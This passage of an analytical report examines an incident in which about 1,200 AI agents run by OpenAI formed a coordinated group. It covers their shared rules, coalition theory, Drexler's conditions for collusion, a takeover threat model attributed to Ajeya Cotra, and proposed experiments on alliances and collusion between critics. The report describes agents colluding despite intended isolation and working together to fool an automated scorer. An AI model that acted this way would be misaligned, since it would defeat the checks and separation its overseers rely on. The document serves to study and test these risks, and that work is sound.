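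About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent, which had taken over the notes of an earlier member, became a leading coordinator. It sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and its share fell from nearly 20% to about 5% as other coordinators emerged. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments it sent them. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

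The agents also developed shared rules that let them put work on hold, veto a plan or name the owner of a job. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the job. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

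Coordination was often poor. The leading coordinator complained about duplicated work, and two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. No one posted in the first, and the second took several hours to come into common use. Agents also caused conflicts by ignoring holds and overwriting one another's work.

Some members risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their computing budget left and persuade them to run these experiments. One agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, but went ahead after another pressed it to keep its promise. Others put themselves first. One agent proposed a kind of experiment, then cancelled its own because the risk was too high for the benefit.

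Coalition theory helps explain why the group held together. Many members believed they could no longer succeed alone, so leaving would not have helped them and they lost little by making a sacrifice. The group mostly produced information, which every member could use without taking it from another, so the agents did not have to divide a fixed prize. That division breaks up coalitions in the three-agent contest.

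The incident also fits most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, they could communicate freely, they saw one another's messages over several days, and the group did not need every agent's help. The large number of agents did not prevent cooperation, probably because no single defector could stop it. OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart, which is worrying for a design like Drexler's.

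### Whether the group achieved more than its members could

The investigators judged that the group passed several milestones that probably no member could have reached alone, even with much more time. This is almost certain for some experiments, because an agent whose run ends during an experiment cannot see the result, and another agent has to receive it.

The evidence is weaker for most of the milestones because no control run had an agent work alone on the same problem with a comparable budget. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is hard to tell how difficult the milestones were without further experiments. The agents also failed to reach their main goal during the period studied, and some of their coordination may have distracted them more than it helped.

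The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

There are further reasons not to generalise from this group. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only about 1,200 joined the group. Most of those ran on one unreleased research model known for its persistence. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of their willingness to help may have come from training. Many also had tasks they could not complete as instructed, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look for help. Agents with different owners and solvable tasks might have ignored one another, as most agents on MoltBook did.

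### A tribe or a step towards takeover

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without leaders or shared plans. Human tribes have shared norms, ideals that lead members to make sacrifices, and institutions that preserve what earlier members learned. Morris sees all three in the incident and considers a tribe a much more powerful form of collective intelligence than a swarm.

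The comparison fits the shared rules, the sacrifices and the notes that agents passed to their successors, but it fits lasting institutions less well. Morris cites the agents' identity checks against impersonation, but the investigators found only 19 agents that had set up such a check by 13 July, and at least one agent trusted a message without verifying it. Unlike early humans, the agents also did not have to develop cooperation from nothing, because their model had learned from human writing and may have had specific training in teamwork.

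Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming interpretation in a personal essay. Six months earlier, most known cases of agents cheating on tests involved a single agent altering a test or looking up its answers. Cotra feels that the July incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking control of the company that built them. She expects leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months.

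Cotra's strongest evidence is the rapid change in scale, cooperation and ambition. But "more than halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance. Cotra herself says the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. When many of them stopped running at once on 12 July, including the leading coordinators of the attack, the group's activity fell sharply. An alliance that lasted a few days among near-identical agents is serious evidence of what such agents can organise, but it does little to show that they would stay loyal once they had power to divide.

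### Experiments on alliances

Researchers could run the three-agent contest with a real job. Any two agents would earn 1 unit to share for completing it, and the researchers would raise the shared reward for all three from 1 to 2 in small steps. Selfish agents that reason well should begin to stay together at 1.5. If copies of one model stayed together well below 1.5 and different models did not, being copies would make agents more loyal than incentives alone do. If different models stayed together only with enforceable contracts, a society of different models would need institutions before it could use its members' abilities.

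To test Drexler's argument, researchers could plant faults in a set of plans and secretly offer both the proposers and the critics a reward for letting the faults through. They would change one condition at a time, such as whether the critics are copies of the proposers, remember earlier rounds or can send private messages. Comparing the share of faults that the critics report under each condition would show which conditions prevent collusion.

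The July incident had no control run, and it needs one. A laboratory could give a harmless research problem to connected agents, isolated agents and one long-running agent in a sealed environment, as in the equal-budget test proposed for unsolved mathematical problems. Some of the connected groups should use a model with no training in collaboration. In others, each agent should also have a task of its own that it can complete, so that helping the group means giving up progress on that task. If those agents kept helping and the group still outperformed the single agent, alliances would add capability even when members had something to lose.
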